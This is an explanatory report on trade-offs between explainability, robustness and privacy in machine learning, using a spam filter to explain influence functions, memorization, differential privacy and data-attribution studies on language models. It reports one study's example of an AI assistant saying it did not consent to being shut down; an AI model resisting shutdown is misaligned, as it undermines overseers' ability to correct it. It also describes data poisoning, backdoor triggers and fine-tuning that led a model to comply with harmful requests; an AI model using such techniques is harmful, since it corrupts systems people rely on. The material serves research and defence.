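# Trade-offs between explainability, robustness and privacy in machine learning

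## What are the five properties, and who needs them?

Machine learning is the practice of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. People usually judge the resulting software, called a model, by its accuracy, the share of new cases it gets right. As banks, hospitals, courts and mail services have adopted models, people have also wanted to know why a model reached a decision (explainability), whether it still works when somebody tries to fool it (robustness), and whether it reveals facts about the people in its data (privacy). Engineers use different techniques for each, and a technique that improves one can weaken another. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warn that it may be impossible to maximise all such attributes at once.

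Explainability and robustness each cover two properties. Someone who wants an explanation may want to find the training examples behind an error or to see the internal mechanism that produced it. Someone who wants robustness may be worried about altered inputs or corrupted training data. The fifth property is privacy, the protection of sensitive information. All five can be relevant in a system as ordinary as a spam filter.

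### How a classifier learns

A spam filter is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the email provider sends everything above some cut-off to the junk folder. To build one, engineers collect old messages (the examples), each with a label, "spam" or "not spam". Many of the labels come from users who press a "report spam" button. The simplest kind of filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and converts the total into a score. The weights are the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets.

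Training means adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the labels. The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. The training program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the examples. Suppose a message that contains the word "invoice" once scores 0.3 and has the label "spam", which counts as 1. Under the standard loss for such a filter, the gradient for the weight of any word that occurs once in the message is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. With a step size of 0.1, the weight of "invoice" goes up by 0.07, whether or not the label is correct, and later messages with that word score slightly higher.

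Neural networks learn in the same way but have many more parameters, arranged in layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's, and the last layer produces the score. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every message, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends. Parameters and activations are together called the model internals.

Engineers keep some labelled messages out of training and use them as a test set. In *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal explain why a high test score can still mislead. The loss may omit something that matters. Repeated testing may lead to overfitting, where a model fits the quirks of particular examples instead of a general pattern. Conditions may also change after release, which Weld and Bansal call common in adversarial domains such as spam detection. In their main example, a model predicted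 deaths from pneumonia accurately on test data but rated patients with asthma as lower risks. Those patients had received faster and more aggressive treatment, which had kept them alive. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have put patients with asthma at the back of the queue.

### Five complaints about one filter

A model has traceable errors to the extent that someone can identify the training examples that contributed most to a given wrong output. Suppose a spam filter blocks an accountant's invoices because, months earlier, impatient users reported a few hundred genuine invoices as spam and the filter learned from those reports. The email provider needs to trace the wrong verdict back to the bad labels. The technique for this is training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to an output or behaviour, often with influence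 functions, formulas that approximate the effect of dropping or reweighting one example.

A charity's newsletter goes to junk, the labels look fine, and nobody at the provider can say what counts against it. The charity wants to know the reasons for the decision, and a list of old messages would not help much with that. A model has readable internals to the extent that a person can work out, from its parameters and activations, how it turns an input into an output. One tool for this is the probe, a simple classifier or direction fitted to activations to test whether they carry a given piece of information. An engineer might record the activations for messages that ask for money and for messages that do not, then check whether a probe can tell the two groups apart.

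A spammer can try to get past a filter by changing only the message, for example by misspelling "pills" or adding a paragraph of harmless office chatter. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered slightly and on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues trace such attacks on the linear classifiers in spam filters to 2004, almost a decade before researchers found them in deep image networks. A model resists altered inputs if its correct classifications stay correct under every alteration within a stated set. For images, researchers can define that set by limiting how much pixel values change, but text has no equally natural measure, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while changing twenty can preserve it.

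The second spammer attacks the training reports. This is data poisoning, adding or altering training examples to change what the model learns. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried it on a spam filter called SpamBayes. They prepared spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, which taught the filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and junk ordinary messages. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless, and a more focused version of the attack stopped a victim from receiving particular emails. Vassilev and colleagues report that, around 2016, real attackers sent millions of emails in several large attempts to poison Gmail's filter and get other malicious mail through.

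A subtler spammer could plant a backdoor, a behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a chosen trigger. He might mark hundreds of his own messages "not spam", all with the same odd phrase in the signature, and later use that phrase to get spam past the filter. A training procedure resists corrupted training data if an attacker who controls a stated share of the examples can change the model's behaviour only within a stated limit.

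The last complaint comes from the users whose mail the provider trained on. A system protects sensitive information if it meets two conditions. It must not reveal the sensitive facts it holds or learned from, and it must neither infer sensitive facts that nobody gave it nor let others infer such facts from its outputs.

Hiding means keeping a system from revealing sensitive information that it holds or that was in its training data. It fails if a stranger submits the text of a letter from a fertility clinic, notices that the filter is unusually confident about it, and concludes that the letter was in the training data. Non-inference means preventing the system, and anyone who sees its outputs, from deriving sensitive information from other facts. Suppose the filter keeps personal settings for each user, and one user's settings have come to favour mail about prenatal vitamins and maternity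 shops. Anyone who reads those settings can work out that she is pregnant, even though no message says so. Restricting access to the training mail would not prevent this.

So the accountant and the provider's data team want traceable errors, the charity wants readable internals (as would a regulator who took up its case), the security team wants both kinds of resistance, and the users want protection. A provider could satisfy any one of them without satisfying the others.

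### Accidents, attackers and threat models

The accountant's trouble and the poisoning attack can both leave a genuine invoice labelled "spam" in the training data, but the labels have different origins. Noisy data is training data with accidental errors, such as wrong labels. Untrusted data is training data that someone with an interest in the model's errors could have written or altered. Reports from the public are usually both. The distinction matters in practice because an attacker, unlike careless users, may coordinate false reports or study the filter's defences.

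An engineer who claims that a filter resists attack therefore has to say which attack. A threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they can see or change, and what they want. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into three groups: making a system unusable, making it give the answers they want, and extracting private information. They rank attackers' knowledge from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters and training data, to black-box, where the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and look at the results. Attackers also differ in what they can control. The spammer who rewords messages needs to control only the messages he sends, while the one with a backdoor needs access to both the training data and the later inputs.

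White-box attackers are the standard worst case in research and a sensible test of a defence, but they may not resemble the attackers a provider actually faces. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector for phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. Among them were 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

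### Memorization and differential privacy

The stranger with the clinic letter was relying on memorization, the degree to which a model's output on an example depends on that example having been in the training set. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, put this into a formula. For a training procedure $A$, a training set $S$, and the $i$-th example in it, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$:

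$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]\;-\;\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $h$ is the trained model, and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without example $i$. The formula uses probabilities because training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data can give different models. We can estimate the value by training the filter many times with the message and many times without it. If the filter gives the message its recorded label in 95% of the runs with the message and 20% of the runs without it, the estimated memorization is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the value exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

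Feldman argues that memorization is necessary for high accuracy on many kinds of data, so better training would not remove it. Real data tend to have a long tail of many rare types of case, each with only an example or two. A filter may see a single message from a dealer in antique barometers. The training procedure cannot tell whether that message represents a small group that will turn up again or is a one-off, and the rest of the data may not help to predict its label. Ignoring all such examples makes a model considerably less accurate. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 types, where the $i$-th most common type has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their type. A procedure that does not fit them well has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15% with ten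 equally common categories.

The same reasoning explains why models memorize some wrong labels, since a lone mislabelled message looks just like a lone correctly labelled one. If a message has many correctly labelled neighbours, memorizing its wrong label doesn't help and can do harm. Experiments fit the theory reasonably well. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated which examples neural networks memorize. These included outliers and mislabelled examples, as well as examples that significantly improve accuracy on similar-looking test images.

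Membership inference is a privacy attack that works out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, did this using only queries to the target model. They trained a second model to recognise how the target's predictions on its training data differ from its predictions on other inputs. One test used hospital discharge records, where a person's presence in the data is itself sensitive.

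Differential privacy is the main formal answer. It guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor, up to a small allowance. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of how defences against different risks interact, give the usual inequality. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record and every set $O$ of possible results,

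$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

In words, for any set of results, the probability that the procedure produces a result in that set from the first dataset is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability that it does so from the second, plus $\delta$. The bound also holds with the datasets swapped. For a spam filter, $M$ is the training procedure and a "result" is a trained model. Engineers usually meet the condition by adding a calculated amount of noise to the gradients during training, which limits how much any single message can influence the trained model.

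Together, the two formulas limit how much the filter can memorize a message. Let $O$ be the set of models that give message $i$ its recorded label, and let $p$ be the probability that training without the message produces such a model. Memorization is then at most $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,p+\delta$. With $\varepsilon=1$ and the 20% from the earlier example, the limit is about 0.34 plus $\delta$, so the value of 0.75 is no longer possible. The drawback is that the filter can no longer learn rare messages one by one. Feldman cites a comparison on photographs of house numbers in which private training reached 82.7% accuracy and ordinary training of the same model reached 92.8%.

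The strength of the guarantee depends on $\varepsilon$. At 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and at 1 it is about 2.7. The 2020 US Census release used 19.61, according to Vassilev and colleagues, which makes the factor roughly 330 million. A guarantee that weak provides almost no assurance by itself. Protection in practice may be much better, because the analysis covers the worst case. How much better is hard to know, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring it by mounting actual attacks. Even a small $\varepsilon$ limits only what one record adds, so people can still infer private facts about someone from patterns in everybody else's data.

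### What "interpretability" has meant

Nothing so exact exists for the charity's complaint. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed research on interpretable models and found no agreed meaning of "interpretability". Researchers wanted it for at least five reasons: to trust a model, to find causes, to know whether the model would work under new conditions, to give human decision-makers more information, and to check that the model's decisions were fair. In Lipton's reading, these reasons all arise from a mismatch between what a test score measures and what matters once a model is in use.

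Lipton divides methods for interpreting models into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a model's decisions without necessarily showing how it works. Transparency can mean that a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that each input and parameter has a meaning, or that there is a proof of how the training procedure behaves. The simple word-weight filter does well on the last two but, with 100,000 words in its vocabulary, fails the first. Cases like this led Lipton to conclude that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks.

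Explanation by example, a post-hoc method, reports the training examples whose activations are closest to those of the input in question. The accountant needs to find the messages that had a large effect on the parameters, and a close neighbour may have had little effect. Lipton also warns that explanations designed to satisfy people can be plausible but misleading, and asks that any claim about interpretability specify a definition. This report therefore treats traceable errors and readable internals separately.

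This discussion already covered robustness, under the heading of new conditions. Lipton mentions images with imperceptible changes that fool a neural network, and also credit scoring. FICO trains its scoring models with logistic regression, a simple linear method, and cites interpretability as a reason. Yet borrowers can raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which makes them no more likely to repay. Lipton does not blame the model's readability for this, but the case is a reason not to assume that a readable model will be robust.

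Privacy is not among Lipton's five motives. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) helps to explain how it was added to the list. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe interpretability as a fallback for when nobody can write a complete test for safety or fairness. People instead ask the system to explain its reasoning and then check whether the reasoning is sound. They list privacy and robustness among the criteria that an explanation might help to check, but they also note that privacy researchers had formalised their own criterion and made rigorous progress with it without needing interpretability.

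Later lists put all of these properties together. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) includes robustness and privacy among the field's aims. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that the European Commission's seven dimensions for evaluating AI systems include technical robustness, privacy and transparency. The properties on such lists differ greatly in how well anyone can check them. For privacy, a provider can prove a bound on $\varepsilon$. For robustness, it can attack its own filter with reworded spam and count the failures. For readable internals, it would first have to decide what to measure, and Doshi-Velez and Kim found little consensus on that.

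## When can a model's error be traced to its training examples?

If the email provider suspects that one mislabelled message helped to block the accountant's invoice, it can delete the message, retrain the filter and see whether the invoice now gets through. This test is called leave-one-out retraining. Checking each of a million training messages this way takes a million retrainings, so researchers usually estimate the result with influence functions instead. Statisticians developed these in the 1970s and 1980s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

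### From retraining to a formula

Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ when the model has parameters $\theta$. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over all $n$ examples:

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)$$

Instead of deleting an example outright, we change its weight by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and ask where the minimum moves:

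$$\hat\theta_{\varepsilon}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\{R(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)\}$$

Every example starts with weight $1/n$, so setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$ is the same as deleting $z$. At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_{\varepsilon})+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_{\varepsilon})=0$$

Let $\Delta=\hat\theta_{\varepsilon}-\hat\theta$ be the change in the parameters. If it is small, each gradient at the new minimum is roughly the old gradient plus its rate of change times $\Delta$:

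$$\nabla R(\hat\theta)+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)+\left[H+\varepsilon\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\right]\Delta\approx 0$$

Here $H=\nabla^2R(\hat\theta)$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The first term is zero because $\hat\theta$ already minimises $R$. The last term in the bracket is the curvature that comes from $z$ itself. It is tiny when $\varepsilon$ is tiny, and the standard derivation drops it, which leaves

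$$\Delta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. Multiplying it by the inverse Hessian gives how far they move, which is farther in directions where the loss is nearly flat than in directions where moving would raise the loss on many other examples.

The provider cares about one wrong verdict more than about the parameters. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on that test message gives the influence of $z$ on it:

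$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

$\mathcal{I}$ is the rate at which the test loss rises as $z$ gains weight. Deleting $z$ changes the test loss by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$, so the training messages with the largest positive $\mathcal{I}$ are the first to check as possible causes of the error.

A one-parameter example shows how accurate the approximation is. A model summarises the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11 with a single number, $\theta$. With the squared loss $L=\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, the best estimate is the mean, 3. The gradient for the last value is $3-11=-8$, and $H=1$ because every second derivative is 1. Removing the last value corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/5$, so the formula gives a change of $-1.6$ and a new estimate of 1.4. Retraining on the four remaining values gives exactly 1.

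The dropped term explains the whole gap. Deleting the 11 removes both its push on the estimate and a fifth of the total curvature, but the formula accounts only for the push. Restoring the missing term makes the bracket $1-0.2=0.8$ and gives $-1.6/0.8=-2$, the true change. For a mean, the error is always $1/n$ of the true change, so it would hardly matter with 4,000 values.

Other errors do not shrink in the same way. If we delete all four 1s, the formula predicts a rise of 0.4 for each, which would bring the estimate to 4.6. The actual estimate becomes 11, the only value left. Adding up the predictions for single examples can badly understate the effect of a group that makes up a large share of the data. Predictions about the loss can also overshoot. For a test value of 1, the loss at the original estimate is 2, and the formula predicts that deleting the 11 will lower it by 3.2, to an impossible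 $-1.2$. The formula treats the slope of the test loss as constant, but the slope flattens as the estimate approaches 1. Influence scores are often more useful for ranking examples than for predicting exact changes.

For a word-weight spam filter trained by logistic regression, the formula gives more influence to messages that the filter fits badly and to messages that few others resemble. It can therefore give very different results from a search for similar examples, the kind of explanation that Lipton described. When Koh and Liang trained a model to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, some 7s in the training data lowered the model's confidence that a test image was a 7, a harmful effect that a search for the nearest images would not have revealed.

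Computing the formula directly is impractical for most models. For a model with 100,000 word weights, the Hessian has 10 billion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing out the Hessian by computing the product $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ in steps, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They do this once for each wrong prediction and then need only one gradient and one multiplication for each training example.

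### Early debugging experiments

The derivation assumes that training has found a single best set of parameters, which is rarely true of neural networks. Koh and Liang tested how much this matters by comparing the predictions with the results of retraining. For logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, the two matched closely. For a small network that had not finished training, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. However, retraining in the second test started from the network's existing parameters, which probably made the match closer than training from scratch would have.

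They then used the method to find a fault they had put into a medical dataset. The data covered about 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals, with 127 features each, and the model predicted whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days. Three of the 24 children under ten had been readmitted. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not, so three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

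Logistic regression is among the most readable models, but its weights did not reveal the problem. The feature marking a patient as a child had a large weight, but 14 other features had larger ones. Koh and Liang picked one misclassified child at random and computed the influence of every training patient on that error. The four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The three who had been readmitted pushed the model towards the error, and the fourth pushed against it. This case was very favourable for tracing an error, because the model's only evidence about young children came from four of the 20,000 patients.

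The other experiment used a real spam dataset with 4,147 training emails. The researchers flipped a random 10% of the labels and simulated a person who checks emails one at a time and corrects any wrong label. They ranked the emails for checking by self-influence, which estimates how much the filter's loss on an email would rise if that email were left out of training. Over 40 repetitions, this order repaired the dataset faster than checking emails at random or starting with those that had the highest training loss.

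Self-influence also finds errors that nobody planted. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) ranked the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by self-influence and judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabelled or ambiguous. The measure is closely related to Feldman's memorization score, so it will also flag rare messages with correct labels, such as the one from the dealer in antique barometers, and a person still has to check the flagged examples.

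The accountant's problem is harder than either test because a few hundred genuine invoices all have the same wrong label, "spam". Removing any one of them hardly changes how the filter classifies the rest, and each may have low self-influence. The provider would do better to start from the blocked invoice and rank training messages by their influence on its classification, as Koh and Liang did with the misclassified child. It should then test the top-ranked messages as a group, since the estimates for single messages may be too small.

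### Scaling up to language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Developers first train it on a very large general collection of text (pretraining) and then on smaller datasets that show how it should behave (fine-tuning). *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied influence functions to pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest models in earlier work had 300 million.

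At this scale the original formula may be undefined. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions, so $H$ may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues replaced $H$ with $G+\lambda I$, where $G$ is an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature and $\lambda I$ adds a little curvature in every direction. The formula now estimates what would happen if the finished model were adjusted to give one text extra weight while staying close to its current predictions and parameters. Training from scratch without that text could produce a different model, and the researchers expect their method to miss large reorganisations that happen during training.

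The next obstacle was the size of $G$. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of $G$ has a trillion entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and describes each with two much smaller tables, here 1,000 by 1,000. One table records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other records how the gradients at its outputs vary together. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature along each direction. The part that takes the most compute needs doing only once per model.

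The remaining problem was searching the training data. Computing a gradient for every text costs as much as pretraining, or millions of dollars per question. As one shortcut, the team considered only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the question, but this misses texts that are related only in meaning. As another, they compressed the gradients for many questions so that a single pass through the data could serve them all. In this way they searched at least 10 million passages, which is only a fraction of the training data.

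Checking the results against real retraining was impractical, so Grosse and colleagues compared them with direct solutions to the modified question, on small models and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older step-by-step method and orders of magnitude faster when there were several questions to answer.

In one example, an AI assistant had said it did not consent to being shut down. In the smallest model, the most influential passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. In the largest, they were related in theme. The top passage was a scene from a story in which a lonely ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. However, the method assigned almost no influence to a passage if the words related to the answer came before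 the words related to the question, even when the passage contained the relevant fact.

The most important result for tracing errors is how concentrated influence is among training passages. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the question. Yet for the eight questions that the team plotted, no single passage had an influence as high as 1, and few exceeded 0.1. An influence of 1 means that one extra copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), describes the models as somewhere between splicing together a handful of examples and drawing evenly on millions. This finding is useful for understanding a model but less so for repairing one, because 1% of 10 million passages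 is still 100,000 passages.

### Two attempts to remove a behaviour

Grosse and colleagues studied only pretraining, so their results help explain why a model could produce an answer but not why the fine-tuned assistant gave it. Two studies from 2026 examined fine-tuning and checked their conclusions by removing data and retraining.

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied OLMo 2, a language model whose developers released its training data and several intermediate versions. Its final training included direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to teach the model to favour the accepted answer over the rejected one. Before DPO, the model refused harmful requests. Afterwards, it still refused them when they had no formatting instruction, but complied with some that did, such as a request for a message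 "spreading false information about a competitor" in at most 50 words.

The researchers collected 150 prompts on which the two versions behaved differently. For each prompt, they fed both versions' answers to the earlier version, averaged its activations for each answer, and subtracted one average from the other. They used the mean of these differences as a probe, a direction in activation space that represented the change in behaviour. They then did the same subtraction for the accepted and rejected answers in every training pair and ranked the pairs by how closely the result matched the probe's direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused.

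The dataset had about 378,000 pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Removing the 30,000 that the probe ranked highest and repeating DPO cut the harmful behaviour by 63% on 120 test prompts, without worsening results on tests of mathematics, instruction following or excessive refusal. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs instead cut it by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics scores. Twenty other language models had written the answers, and removing everything from the four worst cut the behaviour by 84%. The probe did better than a gradient-based method and a language model acting as judge when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but worse than both when they removed the smallest number of pairs. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run on the whole dataset, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

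Goodfire argues that the success of swapping suggests many of the pairs were mislabelled. The examples support this, but the 78% figure alone is weaker evidence than it seems. Swapping makes 30,000 pairs that taught the model to comply teach it to refuse instead, which could reduce harmful answers even if the original labels had done little to cause them.

Rosser and Lee, working with Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, expected similar success with the next model in the series, OLMo 3, but mostly failed. They took a version that had been through pretraining and an additional stage rich in mathematics, code and instructions, and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 example answers, a 1% sample of the official dataset. To save computation, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

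In one study, researchers chose seven behaviours that seemed to appear during fine-tuning, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the training examples by how responsible they seemed, using four methods: a probe, a comparison of activations, EK-FAC and a language model judge. They retrained the model without the top 10% or 25% and compared the results with removing the same number at random. For most behaviours, no method did clearly better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained the word "valid" near words like "feelings", but removing the 10% that seemed most responsible did not make the model tell users their feelings were valid any less often. Removing every bold marker from the training data did not reduce bold text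 either.

Refusal was the exception, because the probe and the judge both found examples whose removal reduced it. To check that these examples caused refusal, Rosser and Lee trained a model only on coding problems. It did not learn to refuse, but refusals appeared when they added the examples that their methods had linked to refusal.

Broken tools probably did not cause the failures. In a separate test, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on this mixture causes emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad behaviour in one narrow area gives harmful answers in unrelated areas. The researchers then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

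| Method | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Comparison of activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

All the methods beat random removal here, and the judge did as well as someone who knew which examples were bad.

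### Why the results differ

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their results on refusal are consistent. OLMo 2's fault was that it stopped refusing certain requests, and refusal was the only behaviour in OLMo 3 that filtering affected. The remaining question is why filtering did not affect the other behaviours.

The difference between the OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 results is better explained by what the models could still learn from the remaining data than by how much was removed. The 30,000 pairs were about 8% of the OLMo 2 data, and Rosser and Lee removed more, 10% and 25%. When they trained OLMo 3 on coding problems alone, it still picked up most of the seven behaviours to some degree. If coding problems are enough to make a model present both sides of an argument, deleting the examples that present both sides will not stop it. In OLMo 2, by contrast, much of the cause was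 one recognisable kind of pair and the output of four models.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of redundancy in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a set of general questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate, while removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40% and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. They repeated each experiment 12 times with different random choices, so the differences are unlikely to be noise. The examples clearly differed in importance, but training on only 5% of them produced roughly the full effect, so even an accurate ranking of examples can be of little use for removing a behaviour.

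Rosser and Lee suggest a deeper reason for the redundancy: fine-tuning may teach some behaviours and only elicit others that the model had learned earlier as part of acting like an assistant. To test this, they cut off answers from the official fine-tuned model just before a behaviour appeared and had the earlier version continue them. For most behaviours except refusal and validating feelings, it continued in the same way, which suggests that it already had them. Rosser and Lee also repeated some experiments on a version without the additional training stage, where there should have been less to elicit, and filtering worked somewhat better.

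The distinction does not explain everything. Validating feelings looked like a taught behaviour, but filtering did not remove it from the main model. OLMo 2 raises a different difficulty. Goodfire could make the earlier version comply with harmful requests by adding the probe's direction to its activations, again only when a formatting instruction was present. Some capacity for the behaviour was there before DPO, and filtering the DPO data still worked. In practice, whether the remaining data can produce the behaviour seems to matter more than where it first came from.­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­

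Differences in set-up also favoured the OLMo 2 study. Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what they have in common and leaves the contrast that the model learns from in DPO. An ordinary fine-tuning example has no second answer to subtract, and the model learns tone, formatting and reasoning from it all at once. The behaviours in OLMo 3 were also harder to measure. On a separate check of whether answers were usable replies from an assistant, the starting model scored above zero 14.5% of the time, the one fine-tuned with little compute 49%, and the official one 98%. Part of what looked like a new behaviour was therefore the model learning to answer questions. In one case a probe seemed to have removed references to ethical frameworks, but the retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant.

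The choice of repair may matter as much as the choice of examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, compares the effects of deleting the examples that influence functions select, giving them more weight and rewriting their answers. It cites several earlier studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering. Deleting an example removes one source of a behaviour, while rewriting its answer can teach the model something else in its place, which would fit the advantage of swapping over filtering in OLMo 2. Rewriting does not always work, however, since removing the bold markers altered every relevant example and changed nothing in the result.

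Researchers also disagree about which ranking method is best, partly because they score the methods differently. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) hid a small number of harmful examples in a larger harmless dataset and counted how many each method found. With the Llama 2 model, about 6% of the top 100 examples from the classic influence function were harmful. For their own method, which compares activations and their gradients, the figure was 99.6%. This is strong evidence that the method can find planted examples, but finding bad examples is a different task from finding the ones that change a model most. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice, a classifier of harmful content separated the two almost perfectly, and EK-FAC did less well. Yet filtering with EK-FAC changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with the classifier.

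### Randomness in training

Training involves random choices, so retraining a model without one example (leave-one-out retraining) does not cleanly isolate that example's effect. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that attribution should predict how removing an example shifts the range of models that training could produce. They describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy", although earlier studies had found that influence functions predict its results poorly in deep networks.

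Suppose the spam filter's score for the accountant's invoice varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and deleting one training message lowers the average score by 0.001. The provider would need 5,000 runs with the message and 5,000 without it just to bring the standard error of the difference down to 0.001. It would learn almost nothing about that message from a single retraining. Removing a few hundred messages together should have a larger effect, which is easier to detect.

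An example's effect on the average prediction can also understate its influence. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found an example whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. An engineer who looked only at averages would have ranked it below another example. In a spam filter, including or removing such a message could affect whether an invoice gets the same verdict after every weekly update.

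The same work gives influence functions a better foundation. The usual derivation requires a single best set of parameters. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead track how a small change in an example's weight affects each step of training. They prove that, if training runs long enough with shrinking steps and settles into a local minimum, the result approaches the influence formula, apart from movement in directions where the loss is flat. The proof needs further technical conditions, but the loss does not have to be convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). In a test on concrete-strength data, the correlation between the two calculations reached about 90% late in training.

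Influence scores are moderately accurate on larger networks. Zhu and Cangelosi trained models on 100 random halves of each of four image datasets and tested how well influence scores predicted the order of the models' outputs. The rank correlations were between 0.43 and 0.50, where 1 would be perfect. A provider can use such scores to decide which training examples to investigate, but it still has to retrain the model to check whether it has found the cause of an error.

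### What the method needs

To trace an error to its training examples, the provider must have kept the messages it trained on, with the labels they had at the time. If it deletes old mail to protect its users, it can no longer trace later errors to that mail. An investigator needs access to the data and usually to the model's parameters or activations. The OLMo studies were possible because the developers had released both. The accountant has neither, and the provider cannot simply show him the influential messages, since they may be other people's private mail.

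The data must also be free of deliberate tampering, since an attacker can anticipate a search and evade it. Koh and Liang used influence functions to make tiny changes to training images that flipped chosen predictions, so a tool for finding harmful examples can also help create them.

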